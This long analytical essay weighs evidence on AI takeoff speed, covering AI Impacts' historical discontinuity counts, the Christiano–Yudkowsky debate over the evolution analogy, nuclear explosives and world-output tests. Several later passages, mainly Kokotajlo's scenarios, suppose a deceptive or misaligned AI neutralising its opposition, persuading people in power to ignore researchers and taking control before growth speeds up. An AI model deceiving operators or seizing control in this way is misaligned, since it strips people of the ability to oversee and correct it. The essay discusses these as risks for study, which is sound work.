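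All three results depend on a single year of earlier progress. If the best program of 2011 had scored one percentage point worse, with an error rate of 26.8%, the past rate of progress would have been lower and AlexNet's gain larger. The calculation with 1 divided by the error rate would then give almost 12 years, enough to pass the ten-year bar. So the data can't really show whether AlexNet was a jump. A longer record might, but it would have to draw on older contests with different photographs.

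### How common jumps have been

The full results are in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). By the last substantial update, in April 2020, the group had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas.

| | All of at least 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

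A single event can cause jumps in several trends, so the 14 large robust jumps come from ten events. Grace lists these as the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a 1987 superconductor.

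AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that were likely to contain such a jump, so its finding of about a third doesn't apply to all technologies. It offers its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The count could also be too low, since the researchers followed some trends only for limited periods and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

On average, a trend had a large robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress. If the average rate held for AI, a given metric would have about a 1% chance of such a jump in any decade, and someone who followed a hundred independent metrics for a decade could expect to find one. A jump in one of AI's many benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence of a jump in AI as a whole. The average is rough because it includes long early periods with poor data,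 and most of the discontinuities date from after 1800.

The count of discontinuities had grown well beyond the five or so cases of 2018, which weakened but did not remove one support for the earlier argument. Grace now found them "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Better suggestions had come in, and a more systematic method had turned up many cases that don't look remarkable on a graph. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cites this work as evidence that large jumps are rare where people put a lot of effort into improving something.

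A sample not chosen for its jumps would be better evidence. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, came closer to this by collecting 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. They began with speedrunning, in which people try to finish computer games as fast as possible, because its records are long and uniform. In both fields the typical improvement shrinks as records accumulate, and their model predicts the size of the next improvement from the number of records so far. They concluded that sudden large improvements in machine learning are unlikely but possible. The scatter in their fitted model implies that roughly one improvement in forty would be more than eight times the typical size for its place in the series. This measures a jump relative to earlier improvements, and doesn't convert directly into years of progress.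 Erdil and Sevilla also had to choose a scale for the error rates, and they tried only one, to avoid fitting the model too closely to the data.

### Jumps and changes of rate

Progress on a metric can also become much faster from some point on, without a sudden jump. Grace counted fairly sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump in AI should also expect faster progress afterwards.

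Part of the link is arithmetic, though. Until 1987 the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) had risen by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. One year of progress at the new rate equals about 14 years at the old one, so it counts as a 13-year discontinuity. Yearly records would therefore pass the ten-year threshold even if the temperature had risen smoothly after 1987. Monthly records of the same curve would show steps of only about one year each, too small to pass. The 1987 superconductor was also a real jump of 140 years, but in less extreme cases the result may depend on how often someone took a measurement.

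The method can also miss a large change of rate. Progress in the land speed record sped up about ninetyfold around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it measured the records against a single straight trend. It found four, of between 12 and 25 years, when it divided the history into several shorter trends.

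Changes of rate matter because some people who expect a fast takeoff base their case on them. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which collects remarks by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, identifies the key disagreement as whether the improvement of early AGI systems will come from existing systems moving along their present curves or from new systems improving along much steeper ones. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. She doesn't see why jumps during a single system's training would matter if the finished system is no great advance on its predecessor. Her answer deals well with jumps during training but does less to settle the original point, since the first system on a steeper curve might be no better than its predecessors and still far surpass them within months.

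Researchers now also test AI trends for changes of rate, which require a separate test from jumps. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' judgment about research experiments with that of human experts. For each possible date with at least three models on either side, the analysis fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. It places the break at the date where the two lines most improve on the fit of a single line. When the benchmark expresses research skill as a multiplier on computing power, there is a clear break in December 2025, at OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When it expresses skill as a multiplier on performance, the best candidate for a break has the same date but isn't statistically significant, since a break that strong would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. So whether an analysis finds a change of rate can depend on the choice of metric, as it can for a jump.

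If the purpose is warning, a jump must also be detected quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulated a world in which the rate of AI progress doubles in 2027, and combined scores from many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's capability. The method detected the change about three months after it happened. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. It may be harder with real data, because simulated capability followed one straight line before the change and a steeper one after it. Erdil and Sevilla left changes of rate out of their model because they had too few examples to test a model that included them. Only a few of their 25 speedrunning series contained a clear break, although each series had at least 50 records.

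### What a past trend leaves out

A large jump need not surprise anyone. The Burj Khalifa, which opened in Dubai in 2010, is a 90-year discontinuity in the height of the tallest building. But it was built in public view over several years, and people could see long before it opened that it would break the record. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles, whose speed someone could have foreseen from the range they needed. Whether people have warning of a jump depends on whether anyone has good grounds to expect the new level, and plans, physical theory or the progress of a rival technology may provide better grounds than the metric's own history.

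In the opposite case, progress stays exactly on trend but still has drastic effects. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Neither year is a discontinuity relative to the exponential trend. Even relative to a straight line extended from the previous year's gain of 44 points, the rise from 66 to 200 would be only about two years ahead of schedule.

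Finally, AI Impacts measures progress against the calendar, whereas Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* measures it against inputs. The company assumes that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but not necessarily with time. If AI systems take over AI research, the company sees a significant chance of a large jump in capabilities over a short period. It would still call this continuous, because research effort would have jumped too. Safety work could keep pace if AI did much of that work as well. Measuring against inputs is sensible for a laboratory deciding when to run its next safety test, because the laboratory knows how much computing it has used since the last one. The measure is weakest on research effort, because nobody has a settled way to add the work of a million copies of a model to the work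 of a thousand people, and a generous enough count can make almost any acceleration fit the trend.

Even on this measure, DeepMind can accept a sudden gain if the model doesn't go from incapable to reliable at a task in one step, such surprises are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, and the gain is confined to a narrow ability. The company argues that a spike in one skill is less dangerous because weaknesses elsewhere will probably still stop the system from carrying out a complex plan. AI Impacts' number of years doesn't capture any of this. By DeepMind's standard, a five-year discontinuity across every skill at once might be harmful even though a hundred-year discontinuity in one narrow skill might not be.

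## Why progress might be smooth in what people are trying to improve

Human evolution is the best-known counterexample to the continuity claim. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. Yet humans have built cities and spacecraft, while chimpanzees have invented very little. If a threefold increase in brain size and some small adjustments made that much difference, a fairly modest change to an AI system might make as much difference to what it can do.

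Christiano thought this was the best argument for a fast takeoff. His answer to it also identifies the quantity he expects to be smooth.

### What evolution was selecting for

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave more descendants. For chimpanzees this has mostly meant finding food, avoiding predators and getting on with other chimpanzees, and hardly ever designing tools or doing science. A skill that evolution barely selects for can stay poor even if a simple change to the brain would greatly improve it, so Christiano is not surprised that such changes existed. If an animal's circumstances change and the skill becomes more useful, evolution starts selecting for it, and it can improve very fast.

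Evolution didn't favour technology all along, even though technology eventually made humans extraordinarily successful. Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's explanation at length. Evolution doesn't favour a trait for the good it would do an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, and somebody who passes on a useful technique may barely benefit, however much the group does.

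He concludes that evolution makes steady progress on the narrow quantity it selects for, while other quantities can change very fast. He thinks human technology is similar, and that features nobody is optimising change suddenly all the time. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly. His claim covers only optimised metrics, meaning those that developers and buyers are trying to improve.

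AI Impacts gives much the same answer. Evolution was selecting for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and it is quite unclear that humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. Language and other ways of sharing discoveries may also explain more of human success than individual intelligence does. If so, someone who deliberately selected for humanlike success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also argues that if larger artificial brains bring outsized gains, developers will want those gains early and will already be using enormous amounts of computing by the time AI reaches any given level.

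### The frontier of trade-offs

One reader restated Christiano's argument in terms of trade-offs, and Christiano agreed that the restatement was accurate. Developers want an AI to have properties such as being general, fast and cheap, and more of one usually means less of another. The best available designs form a frontier, on which no property can improve unless another gets worse. The claim is that this frontier moves slowly, so nobody suddenly produces a system that is far better all round.

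A single property can still jump, because developers can move along the frontier. Suppose a company can build either a fast specialist system worth 100 to its customers or a slow generalist worth 95. A year later, the specialist would be worth 108 and the generalist 110, so the company switches to the generalist. The value of its product has risen by 10%, but its generality has gone from low to high in one step.

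Christiano argues that if universality, the ability to learn almost anything given enough time, is very helpful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so the first universal systems will be rather weak. Yudkowsky thinks this is "very plausibly true" but doesn't settle much, because somebody could give the weak system a hundred times more computing power as soon as it looked exciting. The system might also begin with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code or doing exact arithmetic.

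The frontier argument gives even less reason to expect smooth progress in abilities that developers aren't trying to improve, such as deceiving operators or seizing control of a government, which few customers want an AI to be able to do. These abilities might improve smoothly as a by-product of general usefulness. But technological ability, the one that jumped during evolution, was also a by-product of what evolution was selecting for.

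### Paying to cross a threshold

AI Impacts also answers the "payoff thresholds" objection, the one about the boat and the next island, with an economic argument. It sees a stronger theoretical reason to expect smooth progress in value than in technical performance.

In its example, today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second. A little more speed is usually only slightly useful, but a gun that fires just above 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than one that fires just below. Buyers would pay a hundred times more for the faster gun, so manufacturers who know this will put effort into developing it, up to the point where it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When they succeed, bullet speed may jump from 100 to 500 metres per second, but there is no huge jump in the value of making guns, and buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price.

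Whether a measure of value stays smooth depends on how it accounts for cost. Suppose an old gun costs $50 and gives its owner $100 of benefit, while a new one costs $5,000 and gives $10,000 of benefit. Each dollar buys two dollars of benefit either way, and an army with $5,000 gets as much from one new gun as from a hundred old ones. But for a soldier who can carry only one gun, the benefit minus the cost rises from $50 to $5,000. Value per dollar is the right measure for a buyer who is short of money, but a buyer who is short of soldiers or time will care more about value per gun.

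The argument also needs a reason for costs to keep up with benefits. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests two. The first is that possible projects get a little cheaper every year, and people carry out each one as soon as it is worth doing. A project that would be a huge bargain this year was already worth doing last year, so somebody has done it. This explanation holds only if people learn of such projects in time. The second is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most and make many small ones, which is possible only if there are plenty of small improvements to find.

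Christiano has a similar rule of thumb. He is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost, although a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case selected for its success. He expects larger jumps in areas where people have spent little. In his view, Go programs improved abruptly because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expects an industry that has invested trillions to be much harder to overtake. But he said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

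Thresholds are common, so the objection also needs a reason why AGI in particular would cross an important one. Human ability is one possible threshold. Humans do most of the world's valuable work, so an AI that went from slightly worse than them to slightly better might suddenly become worth a great deal. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, and that a machine will overtake them on some tasks long before others. This seems right unless an employer has to choose between a person and a machine for a whole job, rather than for each task.

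People can also make up for what a machine lacks. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. This doesn't work for every skill, because if a computer reacts quickly but can't drive safely, nobody can combine its reactions with a human's steering. Ngo points out that animals get no such help, since each has to be good at everything it needs to survive. That is another reason AI's usefulness might rise more evenly than evolution's results suggest.

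### New abilities and broader metrics

AI Impacts doubts that AGI could start at a high level on something important without a jump in some older and broader metric. It argues that a new ability matters only if it serves a purpose people already had, and that they will have made earlier progress towards that purpose by other means. Since jumps in broad metrics seem to be rare, AI Impacts infers that important abilities seldom start at a high level.

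Broader metrics tend to be smoother. AI Impacts expects miles travelled per dollar to be more discontinuous for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and more discontinuous for scooters than for all transport. This is partly because of averaging. If an index of military technology is the average of a thousand equal parts and one part improves a hundredfold, the index rises by only about 10%. If that part is the atomic bomb, the index badly understates the change.

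An index that weighted each part by its true importance would jump, as AI Impacts expects. But someone would have to choose those weights before the new ability existed, or recognise its importance soon afterwards. An ability that nobody has used yet may also have no effect on profits or any other broad measure of results. The argument is therefore better at showing that an important ability would eventually make some broad metric jump than at showing that someone would see the jump in time.

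### Small changes with large effects

In his 2021 reply, Yudkowsky says Christiano's essay has "an argument from ignorance" at its core. By his account, Christiano points out that evolution was doing something different from AI developers, then returns to assuming that progress is smooth by default. Yudkowsky thinks the human case is informative whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added many between chimpanzees and humans. The brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also handle chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concludes that there must be small changes to a mind that open up many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across one of them.

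He accepts that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned a range of games, were already better than chimpanzees at many things, though only shallowly. But he sees no reason to assume that such systems will transform the economy before someone finds a deeper generality.

Human evolution shows that a short route to human abilities exists, but it doesn't rule out a more gradual one. Christiano claims that developers who select for usefulness will find many valuable intermediate systems that evolution had no reason to produce. If such systems are possible, we can't infer how many there are from one case in which evolution skipped them.

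Christiano also limits how far the example should change anyone's mind. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the human case, that his story about selection is true if intelligence isn't inherently jumpy. If his story reliably predicts a sudden human jump, then the chance of seeing one is at least *p* even without inherent jumpiness. Seeing it can therefore multiply the odds in favour of inherent jumpiness by at most 1/*p*. Someone who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks *p* is 50% should end up no higher than 33% (2 to 4). If *p* is only 5%, they could rise to 83% (20 to 4). Yudkowsky in effect answers that *p* is low, because specific theories that explain away the few contrary examples often aren't very probable to begin with.

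Ngo estimates a probability for each half of Christiano's comparison. He gives a 50% chance that some simple change would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. He treats these numbers as rough guides, and the essay moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

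His leading explanation for why other animals lack advanced culture, at 45%, is that evolution wasn't directly selecting for it, which is close to Christiano's explanation. But he gives 40% to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until an animal's reasoning and social skills are nearly human, and 15% to its being too complex to evolve before then. If culture only becomes useful late, its usefulness could rise steeply even under direct selection. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *q*. The skill then lasts for about 1/(1 − *q*) learners before someone gets it wrong, which is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. So a small improvement in memory could make culture much more worthwhile. Some skills are much easier to copy than others, though, so the total number a group can keep might still grow gradually.

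AI developers might also miss something simple because they don't believe in it. Many researchers gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits of such networks. How much such a mistake matters depends on how ideas combine with computing. If more computing can substitute for a missing idea, steady growth in computing smooths out progress. If the two are complements, the idea becomes more powerful the longer people overlook it. For example, suppose performance grows as computing to the power 0.5, and a new method raises the exponent to 0.7. The method improves performance about sixfold for someone with 10,000 units of computing, and about fortyfold for someone with 100 million. Ngo's best guess is that AI has moved from substitutes towards complements.

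Developers may also fail to select for usefulness. They train models on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. Usefulness is then partly a by-product of training, much as technology was a by-product of evolution. Christiano replies that such shifts do happen within a single training run but not across the machine-learning community. Ngo finds this plausible as a description of the past, but points out that alignment problems have also appeared only in isolated cases so far, and many people expect them to get worse. Christiano's reply is strongest when many developers are training systems that differ only slightly. It is weaker when one training run uses a large share of the field's resources, because a surprise in that run would affect the whole field.

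Yudkowsky also doubts that investors will focus on the right kind of AI. Somebody could spend $1 billion on computing for the key path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if the industry was spending far more on other kinds of AI. He compares this to the Wright brothers' share of all research on travelling machines, and the first atomic pile's share of all military research. Whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary, since few of the many people working on transport in 1903 were working on powered aeroplanes. A forecaster who expects smooth progress in crowded fields therefore has to say in advance which field AGI will belong to.

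*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* contains the opposite objection, that optimising a metric makes a jump in it more likely. A search aimed at a score is more likely than a search aimed at something else to reach a cliff, where a small change in design greatly changes that score. This is correct if such cliffs exist. Optimisation produces smooth progress only if there is also the supply of small improvements that Grace describes.

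Other critics of the evolution analogy think the human jump had causes that AI doesn't share. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden increase in an AI's capabilities, which some researchers predict partly because of what happened to humans. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that animals lose most of what they learn when they die, so each generation has to start again, and that culture let humans keep much more of it. AI developers already keep what a model has learned, so they have no similar loss to fix. If this is correct, the human case would be weak evidence about AI even if evolution had always selected for intelligence.

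### The record by class of metric

If people make smooth progress in what they are trying to improve, jumps should be rarer in metrics that are closer to the purpose of the work. AI Impacts' historical trends allow a rough test of this, because AI Impacts classifies the metrics. A feature, such as the size of a ship or the intensity of a light, measures something good that falls well short of the whole purpose. A performance proxy, such as the amount of cotton a worker gins in a day, approximates the purpose. A value proxy, such as the real price of books or the cost-effectiveness of explosives, approximates what the result is worth, all things considered. AI Impacts also separates metrics for usable products from technical ones, which measure basic physical quantities.

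| Class of metric | Trends | With a discontinuity of at least 10 years | With one of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| All other classes | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

The optimisation argument predicts this pattern, and for large jumps the gap between 69% and 0% looks impressive. If the trends were independent and the classes made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

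However, the trends are not independent. Four of the 38 track the heights of tall structures in slightly different ways, and many of their jumps come from the same few buildings. AI Impacts also chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, and it may have found them in different ways for different classes. It might have noticed ship size, for example, because one ship was famously enormous. Record length may matter too, since a trend that covers more centuries has had more chances to jump.

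Six performance proxies are also a very small sample. If 39% of all such trends contained a large jump, a sample of six would still have none about one time in twenty. The count of zero depends on a judgment about cotton gins. Inventions of 1747 and 1788 look like discontinuities of more than a thousand years each in the amount of cotton ginned per worker. AI Impacts reasonably suspects that these only reflect how little is known about earlier gins, but counting either of them would raise the share from none to one in six.

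Value proxies would be the best test, because the gun argument is about value after costs. AI Impacts found too few of them to give them a separate column in its table of results, so they are counted under the other classes. Their records are also poor. For example, the price of books fell steeply after the printing press, but the earlier trend is too unclear to show whether this was a substantial discontinuity. The data therefore slightly favour the optimisation argument, but they provide the least evidence about value after costs, to which the argument applies most directly.

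### Nuclear explosives

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* examines a case in which a technical metric jumped but a value proxy perhaps did not. The technical metric is the energy an explosive releases per unit of weight, relative to TNT. Chemical explosives had improved very slowly since gunpowder. AI Impacts finds that the atomic bomb Fat Man was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend if earlier progress is extended as an exponential. It was still more than 3,000 years ahead if the trend is a straight line or an exponential that leaves out gunpowder.

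*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) attributes the jump to physics. Atomic nuclei typically store about a hundred thousand times more energy per unit of mass than chemical bonds, with little in between. A nuclear explosion also needs a critical mass of material to sustain its chain reaction, which made it harder for inventors to start with feeble bombs and improve them, in the way that the first record-breaking turbojet cars were only slightly faster than earlier cars. The United States later built a nuclear weapon equivalent to only about ten tons of TNT, but it was small as well as weak, so such weapons don't provide a series of small steps in energy per weight.

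The costs tell a different story. AI Impacts estimates them in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, around 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, around 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average including development | $111,000 |

On these figures, the first atomic bombs produced explosions no more cheaply than TNT. But the evidence is weak. The estimate for one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot about to drop Fat Man told an admiral that it had cost about $25 million. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, whereas the nuclear figures cover the whole bomb, so the comparison probably understates the cost of the older weapons. AI Impacts also lacks the long record of earlier prices it would need to measure a discontinuity.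 It concludes only that nuclear weapons don't clearly represent progress in cost-effectiveness.

If the costs were in fact similar, it isn't obvious why. Grace points out that the bomb doesn't fit the idea that people take up projects as soon as falling costs make them worthwhile. Even physicists generally thought nuclear bombs were impossible until a few years before the first ones, so nobody had been waiting for the price to come down. Her later essay suggests a mechanism closer to the gun example. The United States was at war and willing to pay for speed, so it developed several ways of enriching uranium in parallel, which accounted for around half the project's cost. It may have gone on paying for speed until the bombs were only about as cost-effective as older weapons. Grace calls her explanations speculative, but this one would account for the much lower cost of other countries' later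 nuclear projects.

On this account, the technology offered a large gain in cost-effectiveness, but the first buyer gave it up to get the bomb sooner. The gain could reappear once speed mattered less. AI Impacts uses a later American plan for 3,000 weapons at $60 billion to derive a very approximate cost of $400 per ton, about a twenty-sixth of the price of TNT. Value after costs can therefore be smooth when a technology arrives and rise steeply afterwards.

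Grace lists measures that would be closer than energy per dollar to what a country at war most wants: destruction per dollar, the effect on the chance of winning the war, and the effect on national interests more broadly. She generally expects progress to be more continuous on measures closer to what people really care about. But she notes that nuclear weapons may be an exception, because one plane can deliver an atomic bomb, while delivering the same explosive power in small bombs requires many planes and crews, which appear to cost much more than the bombs.

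Historians dispute how much the two bombs of August 1945 contributed to Japan's surrender. Some give at least as much weight to the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, the firebombing of Japanese cities and the naval blockade. But nuclear weapons had an enormous long-term effect on strategy, which would have been hard to predict from a chart of explosive energy per dollar in 1945. By 1950 the United States had built its forces around these weapons, partly because it believed they were cheap, and it went on to spend more than $5 trillion on them.

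### Buyers for whom cost hardly matters

The gun argument assumes that extra spending eventually uses up most of the gain from crossing a threshold. Whether it does depends on how much the buyer values the gain. Suppose a weapon costs $20 billion and raises a country's chance of winning a war from 50% to 95%. If the country values victory at $50 billion, the improvement is worth $22.5 billion, so the weapon is barely worth buying. If it values victory at $2 trillion, the improvement is worth $900 billion, and the cost uses up very little of that.

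The second country would gladly spend more to get the weapon earlier, as the United States may have done with the atomic bomb. But it can spend only what it has, and beyond some point more money won't speed up the work. If the gain is still far greater than the cost at that point, the country's position improves suddenly when the weapon arrives. Christiano expects weaker versions to come first because rivals who saw the same opportunity could have started sooner. That requires the rivals to have known about the opportunity and a weaker version to be worth having. In the late 1930s physicists had only just come to believe that an atomic bomb was possible, and a bomb with half the critical mass would not have exploded.

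Commercial AI seems closer to the conditions that the optimisation argument needs, because many developers are competing, customers compare prices, and people can use a system that does only part of a job. It is reasonable to expect smooth progress in usefulness per dollar there, though more because the argument is plausible than because the historical data confirm it. But a government that fears defeat, or a group trying to take power, may care about a single result and be willing to pay almost anything for it. What AI is worth to ordinary customers, after costs, could change smoothly while what such a buyer can do changes suddenly.

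## World output and revenue as the test

Christiano judges takeoff speed by the whole economy, where ordinary customers far outnumber governments that fear defeat. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, world output doubles in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

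The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling starts. If the two could overlap, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period in which output at least doubles, as long as output doesn't fall in the other three years. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

He chose output because faster growth is one simple consequence of incredibly powerful AI, and he thought it "a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages". Merely very powerful AI might bring growth of 50% a year, and he thought it would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to go from that to 100%. He wanted to establish that incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that has already become strange. Output stands in for that strangeness, and is useful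 only to the extent that the two rise together.

### Smooth curves on both sides of the line

A takeoff can fail Christiano's test without any jump. In a later comment he described a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

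If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only half of human output. Over the previous four years, total output has risen only from about 1 to 1.5 times human output, so the takeoff is fast. Yet AI output grows exponentially without a break in both cases, and AI Impacts would find no discontinuity in either. Whether the takeoff is fast depends on how quickly AI output grows compared with the rest of the economy.

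Christiano at first gave a 30% probability to a fast takeoff in this sense. In the later comment he raised it to 40–50%, but he now put nearly all of that on worlds close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to the abrupt scenarios people usually mean by a fast takeoff. So his forecast moved towards "fast" on the output test while he became more confident that there would be no large jump.

### Two precedents, both prehistoric

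Christiano once described his threshold as roughly set to break any plausible historical precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) had already checked estimates of world output going back to prehistory to see whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. It found two possible exceptions.

World output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. This earlier case, which coincides with the beginning of agriculture, is less certain because the records are sparse, but at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, output would have taken around 45,000 years to double.

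Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300, although it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. This is nearly an exception, but not quite, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

The prehistoric figures are weak evidence about output. They seem to combine population estimates with an assumption that output per person hardly changed, so they mostly show that population growth sped up. When someone pointed the cases out to Christiano, he withdrew his remark about precedent but suspected that better data would make both accelerations look more gradual. A takeoff just fast enough to fail his test would then resemble the agricultural revolution at perhaps 10,000 times the speed.

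By this test, the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff and is not on the list, even though it came with an enormous shift in power between countries.

### Whether control is lost before growth speeds up

In his essay against GDP as a metric, Kokotajlo argues that faster growth would be an effect of more capable AI and would come after a lag. The point of no return would also come after a lag, but it may depend on different abilities and the lag may be different. Suppose AI that could greatly accelerate the economy appears in 2030 and takes five years to do so, while AI that could take control appears in 2032 and needs one year. Control is then lost in 2033, two years before growth speeds up, even though the economically useful AI came first.

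He gives several reasons to expect a longer lag before growth speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but a political faction could easily afford one as its strategist. Accelerating the world economy means designing products and robots, testing them, and building factories and chip plants, often in competition with established companies. That could take longer than seizing power, since Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A misaligned AI might not need to conquer anything at first, because it would only have to persuade those in power to keep ignoring the small group of researchers trying to stop it. Rival powers might also keep their best AI out of the market, or AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that nobody could agree on what to do.

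Kokotajlo doesn't think these arguments are conclusive, and he accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years later. A long list of scenarios for one order of events doesn't make that order likely, since somebody could write a similar list for the opposite order. But the list does mean that anyone who treats growth as a measure of risk has to explain why the two lags should be about the same. It also undermines the common inference that transformative AI must be at least several years away because otherwise it would already have shown up in output.

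His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution conventionally begins around 1760, and growth in world output accelerated around 1850. For many of the conquered peoples, something like a point of no return had passed before world output left its earlier trend.

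A commenter on the essay disputed that growth before 1700 had been ordinary. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population growth doubled between the same periods, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. Kokotajlo replied that in his data world output had grown by 0.47% a year in the early fourteenth century, so an observer before 1700 could have attributed the later growth to recovery and noise. The commenter answered that growth from 1000 to 1500 had been unusually fast even with the disasters included. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, because growth would probably accelerate there first.

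Kokotajlo describes two futures to show how far the output test can depart from what people care about. In the first, companies invent highly profitable AI products, everyone is alarmed, there have been many small accidents, and no project is far ahead. But new products take years to spread, whereas a deceptive AI only has to neutralise its opposition, so humans lose control before output accelerates. Soon afterwards, AI research speeds up so much that growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. This takeoff is fast by the output test but slow by his own five conditions.

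In the second future, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and, together with a leading company, builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is good enough at predicting people to neutralise its opposition quickly. Because the AI is expensive and held back by restrictions and shortages of computing, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The takeoff is therefore slow as measured by economic statistics, even though the loss of control was sudden.

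By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier products. A company could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better system existed. This seems right for software that a customer can start using the same day, but less convincing for anything that needs a factory, a building permit or a reorganised company. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo, could lower output at first, while businesses paid for the changes needed to use them.

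### Pricing goods that become almost free

Measured output also depends on how statisticians add different goods together. Suppose people buy a fixed basket of goods for $100, with $50 going to things AI can make and $50 to things it can't. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same resources can produce about 1.8 baskets. If AI makes its half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same resources can produce just under 2. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do therefore changes total output by only about 10%.

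An index that weights each kind of good by its share of spending could produce a very different result. If people kept spending half their money on the goods that had become cheaper, a ten-thousandfold fall in price would raise measured output a hundredfold. In practice, people would probably buy all they wanted of these goods and spend more of their income on the rest, which would bring the result back towards the smaller figure. Both indexes are reasonable, so whether a takeoff passes Christiano's test could depend on a convention in national accounting.

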